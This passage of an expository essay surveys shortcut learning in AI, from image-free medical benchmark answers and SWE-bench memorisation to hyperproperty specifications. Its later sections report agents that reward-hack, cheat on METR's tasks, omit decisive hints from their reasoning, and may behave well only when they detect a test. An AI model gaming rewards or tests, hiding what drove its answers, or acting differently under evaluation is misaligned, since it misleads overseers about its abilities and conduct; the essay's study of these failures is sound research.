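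Much of this instability came from the validation set. For P-ClArC and RR-ClArC, the researchers tried many settings and kept the version with the highest validation accuracy, averaged over the groups. With two pictures in a rare group, accuracy on that group could only be 0%, 50% or 100%, so one picture could move the average by 12.5 points. On Follicles, where the groups were larger, the P-ClArC version they kept scored 76.6% on new pictures, when a different way of computing the shortcut's direction would have scored 81.1%. Group DRO and last-layer retraining had few or no settings to search, so there was less chance of selecting a version that got the few rare pictures right by luck.

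CFKD's main practical advantage is that it needs no group labels, but a teacher has to judge many altered pictures. The experiment generated four for every original, so a human teacher would have had to judge about 4,000 for a collection of 1,000. Delzer and Bender instead used a network as the teacher, and trained it on a version of the data in which all four groups were equally common. A developer who had such data could train the classifier on it directly. The results therefore show what CFKD can do with a very good teacher, and its value in practice depends on whether people can judge the pictures nearly as well.

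## Do current language models and agents still take shortcuts?

Larger language models do much better than BERT on tests such as HANS, but models from 2025 and 2026 still take shortcuts. How much they rely on shortcuts varies a lot between models and between tests.

### Medical questions without the picture

Many of these models are multimodal, meaning they accept images as well as text. Developers measure how well a model understands images by asking it questions about them. To check whether the model needs the images to answer, researchers can ask the same questions without them, much as they hid the premise in the inference datasets.

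Gu, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Readiness*, did this with multiple-choice questions from two medical journals, the *New England Journal of Medicine* (NEJM) and *JAMA*. Each question has a short case history and one or more images, such as an X-ray or a photograph of a patient's skin. These are five of the six models they tested:

| Model | NEJM, with images | NEJM, without | JAMA, with images | JAMA, without |
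|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 80.9% | 67.6% | 86.6% | 82.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 80.0% | 65.0% | 84.8% | 74.9% |
| o3 | 80.9% | 67.0% | 84.8% | 82.7% |
| o4-mini | 75.9% | 66.5% | 80.5% | 78.4% |
| GPT-4o | 66.9% | 37.3% | 69.9% | 68.9% |

Doctors also use the case history, and it may be enough for a diagnosis, so a good score without the image doesn't prove that a model used a shortcut. The researchers therefore picked 175 NEJM questions that clinicians agreed nobody could answer without the image. Some consisted of little more than "What is the diagnosis?" GPT-5 got 66.3% of these 175 questions right with the image and 37.7% without it, when guessing would give 20%. GPT-4o scored only 3.4% without the image because it usually refused to answer, which was arguably the best response.

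If the questions themselves contained no clues, the clues were probably in the answer options. When the researchers reordered the options, GPT-5's score without images fell from 37.7% to 32.0%, a difference of ten questions. When they replaced all four wrong options with irrelevant ones from other questions, it fell to 20%, which is chance. With the images, the same replacement made the questions easier, and GPT-5's score rose from 66.3% to 90.9%. GPT-5 may have seen some of these published questions in training, or the question writers' wrong options may contain clues to the right one. The experiment can't distinguish between these explanations.

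In a further test, Gu and colleagues took 40 questions and replaced each image with one that matched a wrong option, making that option correct. GPT-5's accuracy fell from 83.3% to 51.7%. They take this as a sign of brittle shortcuts, though they acknowledge that the new images may have been harder to read. The 51.7% is also evidence that GPT-5 was using the images, since the text had not changed and only the new images made these answers right.

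Models asked about a missing image often describe it anyway. In *Mirage*, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) put 200 questions about images to models including GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, without supplying the images. On average, the models confidently described details of the nonexistent image more than 60% of the time. On six widely used benchmarks, four models kept on average 70% to 80% of their normal accuracy when the images were removed.

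That figure overstates the problem because it includes lucky guesses. On MicroVQA, a set of 1,042 questions about microscope images with options from A to E, GPT-5.1 scored 61.5% with the images and 43.8% without them, so it kept 71% of its accuracy. But random guessing would score about 20%, which is a third of 61.5%. If we subtract 20 points from both scores, GPT-5.1 kept 57% of its accuracy beyond guessing. Guessing has a larger effect on a yes-or-no benchmark such as VQA-RAD, where it would score 50%, or two thirds of a score of 75%.

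Asadi and colleagues also tried to clean three of the benchmarks by removing every question that at least one of three models had answered correctly without the image. About a quarter of the questions remained. GPT-5.1 scored 15.4% on the remaining MicroVQA questions, which is below chance. These results partly reflect how the researchers chose the questions. If three models guessed independently among five options, at least one would be right on 49% of questions (1 − 0.8³), so guessing alone could remove about half of a good benchmark. The remaining questions are also ones whose wording led all three models to a wrong answer. The researchers say the cleaned scores are useful only for comparing the models used in the cleaning.

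### Where the clues come from

A model can answer a question about a picture it hasn't seen by using general knowledge or patterns specific to a particular benchmark. Only using the benchmark's patterns is clearly a shortcut. Brown, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmark Designers Should "Train on the Test Set"*, separated the two by dividing a benchmark's questions into five parts. They trained a text-only model on the questions and answers in four parts and tested it on the fifth, repeating this until they had tested every part. They then compared the model's scores before and after this training. Any improvement must come from patterns in the benchmark, since the model already had its general knowledge.

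| Benchmark | Before training | After training on the other parts |
|---|---|---|
| VSI-Bench (rooms filmed on video) | 24.7 | 42.7 |
| CV-Bench (objects in photographs) | 47.3 | 60.3 |
| MMMU (academic subjects) | 34.2 | 33.6 |

VSI-Bench and CV-Bench use questions generated from templates, and the answers follow patterns that are easy to spot. More than half of VSI-Bench's counting questions have the answer "2". When CV-Bench asks which of two objects is closer to the camera, books are the right answer in 60 of the 64 questions that mention them, and a bookcase is never the right answer in the 42 that mention one. MMMU has few such patterns, but GPT-4o answered 52.3% of its multiple-choice questions correctly without the image, probably by using what it already knew.

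Learning these patterns can raise a model's score even when it isn't given the videos. Brown and colleagues trained a video model on 10,000 new questions made from VSI-Bench's templates. Its score rose by 20.4 points with the videos and by 18.8 points without them. A developer who looked only at the first number might have thought the model had become much better at judging space.

Asadi and colleagues trained a small language model that cannot process images on the public questions of ReXVQA, a very large set of multiple-choice questions about chest X-rays. On held-out questions, it beat the leading multimodal models and scored more than 10% higher than radiologists on average. The result shows that a high score on the benchmark doesn't require looking at the X-rays but, like the hypothesis-only classifier's score, it doesn't show that the multimodal models relied on clues in the text. The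 small model had also trained on hundreds of thousands of questions from the same source, which the radiologists presumably had not.

### Does the model use the picture when it has one?

*Vision-language models for chest radiography do not always need the image* (Lotfinia, Ziegelmayer and colleagues, 2026) tested how eight systems use an image by changing it while keeping the question the same. The systems first answered 2,548 yes-or-no questions about chest X-rays, most of which asked whether an X-ray showed a given finding. For the questions about findings, the researchers then replaced each X-ray with another patient's. In one swap the correct answer stayed the same, and in the other it was reversed. A system that read X-rays perfectly would change none of its answers after the first swap and all of them after the second.

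| System | Accuracy, original X-rays | Correct answers changed, same-answer swap | Correct answers changed, opposite-answer swap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 26B | 68.8% | 22.3% | 53.6% |
| Qwen3-VL 32B | 65.0% | 25.7% | 48.4% |
| MedGemma 1.5 4B | 58.2% | 23.9% | 53.5% |
| MedGemma 27B, text only | 55.3% | 0% | 0% |
| LLaVA-Med 7B | 47.9% | 0% | 0% |
| Mistral Small 4 119B | 46.6% | 13.6% | 15.0% |

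LLaVA-Med, a medical model, answered yes to every question. Mistral Small changed its answers about as often when the right answer stayed the same as when it reversed, so the image affected its answers but didn't help it choose the right one. The top three models did use the X-ray, but they kept about half of their correct answers when the X-ray showed the opposite, so those answers didn't depend on the patient as they should have.

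Accuracy alone would have hidden much of this. A version of MedGemma that never received an X-ray scored higher than LLaVA-Med and Mistral Small. In one group of questions, every finding was present, so always answering yes would have scored 100%. The version without X-rays scored 91.8% on that group, higher than Gemma 4, the best of the multimodal models.

Like the balanced set of arguments that BERT failed on, the swap prevents a model that ignores the image from scoring better by using clues in the wording. All eight systems tested were open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, and larger commercial models may do better.

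One of the newest models clearly does use images, at least on one test. *Humanity's Sixth Sense* (2026) is a benchmark of 522 tasks that require intuitive judgments about pictures and other media. GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's flagship model, scored 53.6% on it, but only 6.6% when the researchers removed the media and kept everything else the same. Without the media, it passed only four tasks on all three attempts. Most of its other successes seem to have been lucky guesses on questions with two possible answers, though the wording of a few questions hinted at the answer. One question was about what had created a "muddy channel" that rescue workers were clearing, and the model reasonably guessed a flood without seeing it.

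This 6.6% shows that people can write visual questions that a very capable model cannot answer from the text alone. Comparing it with the 70% to 80% in *Mirage* does not establish that newer models have stopped using shortcuts, because both the benchmarks and the models are different.

### A coding test that models had seen

A model can also get a test question right by memorizing the answer. A held-out test normally catches this, but developers train large models on text from all over the internet, which may include the test.

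SWE-bench Verified was for a time the standard test of whether a model can do a programmer's work. It consists of 500 real problems from 12 open-source software projects. The model gets a description of each problem and the code from before it was fixed, and must write a fix that passes tests it can't see. OpenAI helped create the benchmark in 2024 and stopped using it in February 2026, for reasons it gives in *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026).

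The company examined 138 problems that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts, with at least six experienced engineers reviewing each one. It found serious flaws in 59.4% of them. That is about 82 problems, or 16% of the benchmark's 500, though people sometimes quote the 59.4% as if it applied to the whole benchmark. Some of the tests accepted only one way of fixing the problem. In one case, they required a function name that the description never mentioned. Other tests checked for improvements that the description hadn't asked for.

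OpenAI also checked its own GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash for signs that they had seen the problems before. Each could reproduce the original fix or specific wording from the description for at least some problems. GPT-5.2 had also solved 31 problems that the company considered almost impossible. Its written reasoning for one of them included a detail from the release notes of a later version of the software.

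The two faults reinforce each other. If a test requires a function name missing from the description, an excellent programmer will probably fail it, while a model that has memorized the original fix can pass. On those problems, memory predicts success better than skill does, like the accidental feature in the 85/95 example. OpenAI concludes that gains on the benchmark increasingly reflect exposure to it. The size of the effect is unknown because the audit doesn't report how many problems each model had seen or how much of its score came from memory.

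Epoch AI, a research organization that runs its own evaluations, also labels SWE-bench Verified "Flawed" on its page about the benchmark. OpenAI recommended replacing the benchmark with SWE-bench Pro, where it found fewer and milder signs of exposure. Success rates on SWE-bench Pro's public problems rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months, and OpenAI has since begun looking for flaws in that benchmark too.

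### Do models mention the hints they use?

Unlike Hans, a language model can explain its answers. Reasoning models write out step-by-step reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. If that text reliably included whatever the answer depended on, people could find shortcuts by reading it.

In *Reasoning models don't always say what they think* (2025), Anthropic tested whether models' chains of thought mention the hints they use. The researchers asked models multiple-choice questions and added a hint that pointed to one of the options, such as a remark that the user favored it. Adding the hint was a counterfactual edit, so they could tell when it had changed a model's answer. In those cases, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint only 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39%.

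Later results are more varied. Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, gave the same six kinds of hint to 12 open-weight models and found that they acknowledged the hints at rates from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for a newer DeepSeek model. Rates also varied by kind of hint. Models acknowledged a user's suggested answer 53.9% of the time, but hints that appealed to consistency only 35.5% of the time. Young also describes a test of DeepSeek-R1 on logic puzzles, in which the model reported 94.6% of the harmful hints but fewer than 2% of the helpful ones.

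These percentages are imprecise because they depend on a judgment about whether a text acknowledges a hint. Young compared three methods of judging this on the same 10,276 cases, and the overall rates differed by up to 12.9 percentage points. For hints about the user's opinion, two of the methods agreed little more than they would by chance. Young also found that the models mentioned hints far more often in their reasoning (about 87.5%) than in their final answers (28.6%), and suggests that they systematically suppress the acknowledgment. A simpler explanation is that final answers are shorter and leave out most of the reasoning.

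In *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, Zaman and Srivastava (2025) object that leaving out a hint doesn't make an explanation false, because a short text can't include everything that influenced a large network. When they allowed models longer reasoning, mentions of hints rose to as much as 90% in some settings. They also found that a hint can affect an answer through the written reasoning even when the reasoning never mentions it. They don't claim that all such reasoning is faithful, and someone looking for a shortcut still needs the explanation to mention it.

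### Explanations that help with prediction

Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, used another standard: a good explanation should help people predict what the model will do next. They asked 18 models questions such as whether a patient with certain symptoms has heart disease, and had each model explain its answer. A second model then had to predict the first one's answer for a similar patient, once without seeing the explanation and once with it. The researchers measured how much of the possible improvement the explanation brought:

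gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

If the predictions are right 70% of the time without the explanation and 80% with it, the gain is 0.10 / 0.30, or 33%. Over 7,000 pairs of cases, the gains ranged from 11% to 37%. For the best models, the explanations corrected about a third of the wrong predictions.

Most of that benefit doesn't require special access to the model. Mayne and colleagues replaced each explanation with one written by a different model that had given the same answer. For the GPT-5 family, the gain fell only from 35.9% to 31.7%, probably because sensible models weigh a patient's symptoms in similar ways. The difference was small but appeared in all five model families, and the researchers consider it evidence that models have some knowledge of their own workings.

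Between 5% and 15% of the explanations led all five predicting models to the wrong answer. In one moral dilemma, GPT-5.2 chose to let a car continue straight and kill four men rather than swerve and kill four women. It explained that it was following a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and the women, it chose to swerve and kill the men.

A model's explanations can help predict its behavior and still leave out a hint that decided its answer. Suppose that a model judges heart disease by chest pain and age, but gives whatever answer the user suggests whenever the user suggests one. Its explanations always mention only chest pain and age. They help predict its answers for ordinary patients, where the user has suggested nothing. The hint test includes only cases where a suggestion changed the answer, and in those cases the explanations omit the suggestion.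 The model would therefore do well on the prediction test and get zero on the hint test.

A prediction test also measures how much information a text carries, which isn't quite the same as whether the text is true. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (Šekrst and Geld, 2026) makes this point about an Anthropic tool that turns a model's internal state into an English description. The tool is trained to write descriptions from which a second network can rebuild the state. But a description can identify a state and still be wrong about what the state does.

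Mayne and colleagues note that hint tests become less informative as models stop following hints. They also acknowledge that their own measure describes only the average case, and that their models had no obvious incentive to give misleading explanations. Together, the two kinds of study suggest that a model's explanation is useful evidence about how it usually behaves, but that the model may still be using a shortcut the explanation doesn't mention.

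### Agents and scores

An agent chooses a sequence of actions and usually learns by reinforcement learning, which strengthens whatever behavior earns a high reward. This creates another way to be right for the wrong reason, because the reward can be a poor measure of what the agent's makers wanted.

The Atari Pinball network in the horse-tag study is an example. It learned from the game's score and scored very well, but Lapuschkin and colleagues' attribution maps showed that it largely ignored the flippers, which human players use to keep the ball in the game. It waited until the ball was near a valuable switch, then nudged the table so that the ball rolled back and forth over the switch and collected points. A real pinball machine would have detected the shaking and ended the game.

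The network behaved the same way in training, where the score rewarded it, so the behavior didn't depend on a change in test conditions. If the aim of pinball is to get points, one could even say that the network played perfectly. Researchers call this reward hacking because the network got its high score in a way that the designers of the score didn't want.

*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) describes an agent that went wrong even though its reward was exactly what the researchers wanted. The agent played CoinRun, a simple video game in which a character starts at the left, avoids enemies and obstacles, and tries to reach a coin. It got 10 points for the coin and nothing for anything else. In training, however, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When the researchers put it somewhere else, the agent still jumped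 over the obstacles skillfully, but it generally ignored the coin and ran on to the end.

This is the stars-and-moons problem with actions in place of labels, because "get the coin" and "go right" earned the same reward in every training level. Langosco and colleagues call the result goal misgeneralization, meaning that the agent remains competent in the new conditions but pursues a different goal from the one its makers rewarded. "Goal" here describes the agent's behavior, and more than one description may fit. For instance, the agent might have been heading for the wall at the end of the level, but further experiments supported "go right".

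An agent that ignores the coin still gets it quite often, because the coin may be in its path. *CoinRun* (2023), a later study of the same problem, reports that an ordinary agent got the moved coin in 59.1% of levels and a baseline agent in 55.5%. The researchers saw the ordinary agent continue past the coin, and they think it may have scored slightly higher because it avoided monsters and lava better. Someone who saw only its success rate might conclude that it usually pursues the coin.

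When Langosco and colleagues put the coin in a random place in just 2% of the training levels, the agent was much more likely to go for it. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports a separate replication in which the coin could be anywhere in the last fifth of the level during training, and the agent then found it anywhere in the level. But such small changes to training aren't always enough. In a maze game, where a mouse had learned to find cheese in the top right corner, the researchers let the cheese appear in a larger and larger area around the corner, and the mouse kept heading for the corner until the area was quite large.

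An agent can also learn the wrong goal when that goal only roughly matches the intended one in training. In another game, the agent got a reward for opening chests, and each chest used up one key. Keys were scarce in training, so collecting every key was a good policy. When the researchers made keys plentiful, the agent often collected all of them before opening the remaining chests, although the extra keys were worthless.

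### When an agent cheats on a test

Newer agents sometimes get credit on tests in ways that the test makers consider cheating, which makes it hard to say how capable they are. METR, an organization that measures what AI agents can do, estimates an agent's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person takes to do tasks that the agent completes half the time. In June 2026, METR estimated the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol at 11.3 hours, about 71 hours or more than 270 hours, depending on how it scored the runs in which the model had cheated.

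The highest of these estimates is about 24 times the lowest, so the model cheated often enough for the scoring of those runs to determine the result. Counting a cheating run as a success credits the model with work it didn't do. Counting it as a failure assumes the model couldn't have done the task without cheating, which is unknown. Leaving it out may bias the estimate, since the model may cheat more on the tasks it finds hardest. METR had said in May that its tasks could not reliably measure anything above 16 hours, so the two larger estimates aren't reliable measurements of ability.

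An estimate like this doesn't reveal why the model cheated. It may have learned a habit that once paid off, with no representation of what the testers wanted. Or it may have represented what they wanted and taken the other route anyway. The table separates this last possibility from the cases of the pinball player and the coin runner:

| Failure | Was the score right in training? | What exposes it | What evidence identifies it |
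|---|---|---|---|
| Shortcut under distribution shift (CoinRun) | Yes, on the training examples | Conditions in which the cue and the intended feature separate | The behavior follows the cue when an experimenter moves it and keeps the rest fixed |
| Reward hacking (Atari Pinball) | No, it rewarded something the makers didn't want | Watching how the agent gets its score, even in the training conditions | A high score together with an independent check that the task wasn't done as intended |
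| Deliberate exploitation | Either is possible | An independent check of the work, including when the system has no sign of being checked | Signs that the system represented what people wanted, and that changing this representation changes what it does |

"Deliberate" here means only that the system represents the intended task and that this representation helps lead it to choose another route. It doesn't imply consciousness or ill will. The categories can overlap, since a deliberate exploiter is often also hacking a reward, and a habit of reward hacking may carry over to new conditions.

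Deliberate exploitation is the hardest to establish. If a model writes that the testers would not approve, that is some evidence, but the hint studies show that such text can be incomplete, and a model may also write this without acting on it. Stronger evidence would come from changing the model's internal state and checking whether its behavior changes. Šekrst and Geld describe a harmless example. Researchers asked Claude Haiku 3.5 for the capital of the state that contains Dallas, and found an internal feature for Texas that became active before the model answered "Austin". When they replaced this feature with one for California, the model answered "Sacramento".

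Even changing a model's internal state and observing the effect on its behavior may not show what that state represents. In a simple reward-hacking test at Anthropic, researchers edited a description of the model's internal state, changing even numbers from rewarded to penalized, and used the difference to alter the state itself. The model's choices changed. Šekrst and Geld accept that the state influenced the choice, but point out that it could have been a belief about the reward, a representation of the instructions, or just a tendency toward certain outputs, since all three would have responded to the edit in the same way.

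### Crediting too much and too little

In the 1890s, the psychologist Conwy Lloyd Morgan advised researchers not to explain an animal's behavior by a higher mental faculty if a lower one was enough. Geirhos and colleagues have adapted this rule, known as Morgan's Canon, for machine learning. In their version, researchers should never credit a model with a high-level ability if shortcut learning can adequately explain its results. Hans and the language model that beat radiologists at questions about X-rays it could not see are both good reasons to follow this rule.

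But the rule applies only if the shortcut explains the results. Clues in the wording can't explain GPT-6 Astra's 53.6% on the visual tasks, because it scored only 6.6% when given the wording alone. A model that uses a shortcut may also have other abilities. The Waterbirds networks, for example, recognized birds well against a gray background.

The opposite mistake, which Buckner calls "anthropofabulation," is to compare machines with an idealized picture of people and fault them for falling short. Crowd workers also made many errors on HANS, so a model that makes some errors there isn't necessarily worse at inference than an ordinary reader. Requiring a model to name everything that influenced its answer may also hold it to a standard that people can't meet. Šekrst and Geld note that psychologists have long found a gap between the reasons people report and the processes that govern their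 behavior. Hans's questioners, for example, didn't know that they were giving him signs, so they would have failed a hint test too.

One way to avoid both mistakes is to give people and machines the same test. Lotfinia and colleagues had three radiologists read the same altered X-rays as their models. On a balanced set of 200 cases, the two who read it scored 86.0% and 82.0%, while the systems scored between 50.0% and 73.0%. The radiologists were clearly better, but they disagreed with the official answer in about one case in six. Those answers came from written reports, and some may have been wrong.

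## What do these cases show about specifying an agent's behavior?

Von Osten asked his horse for right answers and rewarded them, and the horse learned to watch his head. People often conclude from this and the later cases that an agent's makers must specify both what it does and why it does it. Some of the claims in that conclusion follow directly from the experiments, but others need evidence that studies of shortcuts can't provide.

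### Good behavior on a sample

At a minimum, these cases show that a system can behave well on every example anyone has tested and badly on others. This is logically possible because a system that has answered seven of ten yes-or-no questions correctly could still answer the other three in 2³ = 8 ways. The experiments show that ordinary training does produce systems that fail on untested examples. The stars-and-moons network and the CoinRun agent both failed this way, as did the 100 copies of BERT, which had nearly the same MultiNLI scores but did badly on HANS to different degrees.

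A random sample does provide a narrower guarantee. Suppose that a classifier makes no errors on n examples drawn at random. With 95% confidence, its true error rate on examples drawn the same way is below the p for which

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, or roughly p = 3/n

so 3,000 correct answers put the error rate below about 0.1%. But this is an average over one source of examples. If that source contains one tagged car in a million pictures, the classifier could get every tagged car wrong and would still almost certainly pass.

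Current language models have the same problem with written principles. *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* (2026) describes models that learned a charter, a document on how they should behave, in an extra stage of training called midtraining. The training texts included many demonstrations of models following it. Results were inconsistent on clauses that the researchers had held out to test generalization. When the researchers also removed demonstrations of those clauses from midtraining, the benefit of midtraining shrank, by a factor of 0.73 for one model and 0.35 for another. Replacing the demonstrations with the same amount of text describing models that followed the clauses did not make up for the loss. This matters because developers hope that such training will carry over to situations they can't demonstrate.

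### Every shortcut produced a wrong output somewhere

The cases don't establish the much stronger claim that behavioral specifications are inadequate in principle, however complete they are. Whenever researchers confirmed a shortcut, they used an input for which the output was wrong, or changed when it should have stayed the same. The classifier called a Ferrari a horse, the COVID-19 model changed its odds when someone swapped a marker, and Hans failed when he wore blinders. A specification that gave the right output for those inputs would have ruled out each of these systems.

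What failed was coverage, because nobody had included the revealing inputs in the test. Biecek and Samek (2025), in *Model Science*, distinguish five levels of evaluation by the data a tester uses, and point out that developers rarely reach the higher ones. The cases fit onto their scale quite well:

| Level | Data the tester uses | A case from the shortcut studies |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The training data | A network that had memorized its examples would pass |
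| 2 | Held-out data of the same kind | The classifier that read horse tags passed |
| 3 | Data from another time, place or device | The COVID-19 models lost half their performance, but a positioning cue still worked |
| 4 | Inputs chosen to make the model fail, without full access to it | HANS exposed BERT's use of word overlap |
| 5 | Inputs chosen with full access to the model | A search using gradients found the watermark in the smiling faces |

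Even at the highest level, the tester judges the model by its outputs and uses the internal information only to find better inputs.

Nobody can specify the right output for every possible input. A color picture of 32 by 32 pixels consists of 3,072 numbers, each with 256 possible values, so there are 256³⁰⁷² such pictures, a number with about 7,400 digits. Most of them are noise and have no right label, and nobody can write down a rule that labels all the others correctly.

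Tests can cover only a tiny fraction of possible inputs, so people need another reason to trust a model on the rest. Knowing why the model gives its answers can provide one. If a classifier's answer never depends on the lower left corner of a picture, and it gets one picture right, it will also be right on every picture that differs only in that corner. A tester who knows that the answer does depend on the corner can predict the mistake with the Ferrari before trying it.

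A tester might edit the corner of a hundred pictures and find that it doesn't affect the classifier's output. Those pictures are still only a sample, though probably a more informative one than unedited pictures, so they don't guarantee that the corner never matters. The developer can guarantee this by cropping out the corner before the picture reaches the classifier, because then no output can depend on it.

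Removing a cue from the input works only if nothing else in the input carries the same information. Geirhos and colleagues describe an Amazon hiring tool that preferred men because it had learned from past human decisions. Removing applicants' names didn't help, since the tool could infer gender from the names of women's colleges.

In this argument, a model's reasons matter because they help predict its behavior. That gives developers a good motive to investigate them, but the argument doesn't show that a complete description of the right behavior would leave anything out.

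### Requirements that no single run can violate

Some requirements about why an agent acts can't be expressed as a rule that judges each run separately. Computer security researchers ran into this problem when they tried to define what it means for a computer to keep a secret. *Mathematical Models of Computer Security* says that security properties "cannot be captured by simply outlawing certain behaviours".

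Goguen and Meseguer (1982), in *Security Policies and Security Models*, introduced the idea of noninterference. Rushby (1992), in *Noninterference, Transitivity, and Channel-Control Security Policies*, explains it as the requirement that nothing one group of users does can influence what another group sees. To check this, one compares the computer's output after a series of commands with its output after the same series without the secret users' commands:

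test(α, a) = test(purge(α), a)

Here α is the series of commands, purge(α) is that series with the secret commands deleted, and test(α, a) is the output when a public user enters the command a after α. For every α and a, test(α, a) must equal test(purge(α), a).

Removing the secret commands and looking again is very similar to removing the tag from a horse picture. The resemblance is even clearer in the version in *Hyper Separation Logic (extended version)* (Gospodinov, 2026), which requires any two runs with the same public inputs to produce the same public outputs, even if their confidential inputs differ. If the picture is the public input and the tag is the confidential one, the tag must make no difference to the output.

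Clarkson and Schneider (2009), in *Hyperproperties*, supply the general theory. A trace is the sequence of states a system passes through in one run. A trace property is a set of traces, and a system, which they model as the set T of all its traces, satisfies the property P when every one of its traces is in P:

T ⊆ P

A hyperproperty H is a set of sets of traces, so in effect it lists whole systems that are acceptable. A system satisfies it when

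T ∈ H

For a classifier, a trace can be as short as one picture and one answer. Take a single photograph of a horse, with and without a tag, and suppose that the only possible answers are "horse" and "car". There are four possible classifiers:

| Classifier | Answer with the tag | Answer without the tag | Does the tag make a difference? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Horse | Horse | No |
| B | Car | Car | No |
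| C | Horse | Car | Yes |
| D | Car | Horse | Yes |

No trace property allows exactly the classifiers for which the tag makes no difference. Such a property would have to allow classifier A, so it would contain the runs "tag, horse" and "no tag, horse". It would also have to allow classifier B, so it would contain "tag, car" and "no tag, car". These are all four possible runs, including both runs of classifier C, so the property would also allow C, whose answer depends entirely on the tag. An inspector who sees classifier C answer "horse" for the tagged picture cannot tell from that run alone what it would have answered without the tag.

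This proof assumes the requirement doesn't include the right answer. If the specification also gives the correct label, "horse," only classifier A satisfies it, and the tag makes no difference to A. In general, if a specification gives the correct label for every picture, and the tag never changes that label, any classifier that satisfies the specification must ignore the tag. A separate requirement about the tag would then be redundant.

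A rule about what an agent's answer may depend on is useful even when nobody knows the right answer. Biecek and Samek describe a study in which researchers gave GPT-4 pairs of clinical cases that differed only in the patient's gender or race, and it suggested different diagnoses or treatments in 37% of the pairs. A reader can notice the difference without knowing which diagnosis was right. But gender is sometimes medically relevant, so someone still has to decide which pairs should get the same answer.

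When the specification allows mistakes, a requirement to ignore the tag can also rule out a classifier that is accurate enough. Suppose that two classifiers are each 95% accurate on 1,000 pictures. One ignores the tag and gets 50 blurry pictures wrong, while the other relies on the tag and gets 50 cars with tags wrong.

The accuracy requirement isn't a trace property either, since one wrong answer doesn't violate it. Clarkson and Schneider give a similar example, a limit on a system's average response time over all its runs. So requirements about reasons aren't the only ones that involve looking at more than one run. Clarkson and Schneider also give the example of a secret split into several shares, which is more worrying for an agent that talks to many people. Each run might reveal one harmless share, while all the runs together reveal the secret.

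A hyperproperty can also be entirely behavioral. "The tag makes no difference" compares inputs and outputs across two runs without referring to anything inside the classifier. The proof therefore shows that rules about single runs are too weak for some purposes, a much narrower result than showing that behavioral specifications are too weak.

### Checking pairs

A requirement on pairs is fairly easy to refute. The Ferrari with and without a tag was enough to show that the classifier used the tag. To prove such a requirement for all pairs, Clarkson and Schneider run copies of the system side by side and treat them as one larger system. *CertiFair* (2022) does this with neural networks by doubling the network, so that it takes two inputs and gives two outputs. A single run of the doubled classifier would include the answers with and without the tag. "The two answers are the same" then becomes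 an ordinary trace property, so the one-picture proof depends on what counts as one run.

Researchers have mostly applied these methods to fairness and robustness. *Verifying Global Neural Network Specifications using Hyperproperties* (2023) includes the requirement that people who differ only in a sensitive attribute, such as race, get the same classification. This has the same form as the requirement about the tag. *Verifying Global Two-Safety Properties in Neural Networks with Confidence* (2024) explains why checking the surroundings of selected inputs can't establish such a property for the whole network, and presents a method that takes the network's confidence into account. A robustness requirement needs some exception, because any classifier that can give two answers has a boundary between them, and two almost identical inputs on either side of it will get different answers.

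Some requirements are harder to check than the one about the tag. In HyperLTL, a logic for hyperproperties, the tag requirement says that something holds *for all* pairs of runs. Other requirements say that *for every* run *there is* another with certain features, such as the same public result but a different secret PIN. *OmegaHyper* (2026) notes that the computation needed for checking grows extraordinarily fast with the number of switches between "for every" and "there is", though most published benchmarks have at most one. The tag requirement has none, so the main difficulty with it is the size of the network and the range of possible pictures. *HypRL* (2025) uses hyperproperties as goals for reinforcement learning rather than for checking.

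A system that chooses among several possible outputs, as most language models do, can also meet a requirement that its possible outputs not depend on something, then violate it when its choices are narrowed. Clarkson and Schneider describe a program that outputs 0, 1 or the value of a secret bit, choosing arbitrarily. Its possible outputs are 0 and 1 whatever the secret is. A new version that always outputs the secret does nothing the old version couldn't have done, yet it reveals the secret every time. Similarly, a classifier that answers "horse" or "car" at random could, after further training, answer "horse" only when it sees a tag, even though every individual run would have been possible before. Developers may therefore need to check such a requirement again after they narrow what a model does.

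### Will more capable agents fail in the same way?

People also cite these cases as a warning about much more capable agents. A classifier differs from such an agent in ways that could make the agent safer or more dangerous.

The horse classifier could learn what its makers wanted only from pictures and labels. The makers of a language-model agent can state their intention in words, such as "get the coin, wherever it is", without formalizing it, and the agent has learned from a huge amount of text in which people explain what they mean. There is some evidence that broader training helps, since GPT-4o, with no training on the inference data, did far better on HANS than BERT.

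An agent can understand the intention and still not act on it, though. BERT seems to have had the grammatical information it needed for HANS but not used it, and the Waterbirds networks could recognize birds but often relied on the background. A more capable agent may also find loopholes that a weaker one would miss. Geirhos and colleagues mention an algorithm that was supposed to learn Tetris and instead learned to pause the game so that it couldn't lose. Knowing that the designers didn't want this would not make the trick score any worse. The newer agents that cheated in METR's evaluation show that greater ability hasn't removed this problem.

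The most important difference between a classifier and a capable agent may be that the agent can detect when someone is testing it. A classifier doesn't represent its test, so a researcher can move a tag without the experiment becoming a cue. Šekrst and Geld discuss work at Anthropic in which researchers compared transcripts from tests and ordinary use, made test prompts more realistic, and directly altered a Claude model's internal state. Each time, the researchers' measure of whether the model recognized a test changed as they expected.

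Šekrst and Geld accept that some internal state tracks the difference between testing and ordinary use. They point out that this state need not be a belief about being tested, because it could represent the artificial style of the prompts or the format of a benchmark. The distinction may not matter much for predicting the agent's behavior. If an agent behaves well whenever a prompt looks artificial, and all its tests look artificial, the tests will be misleading even if the agent has no concept of a test.

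The requirement that testing should make no difference has the same form as the one about the tag:

f(task, under test) = f(task, in use)

Testers normally see only how an agent behaves under test. An agent that behaved well only under test would pass a million tests as easily as a thousand, however varied the tasks, and the 3/n guarantee would apply only to tasks given under test. The positioning cue in the COVID-19 X-rays caused a milder version of this problem.

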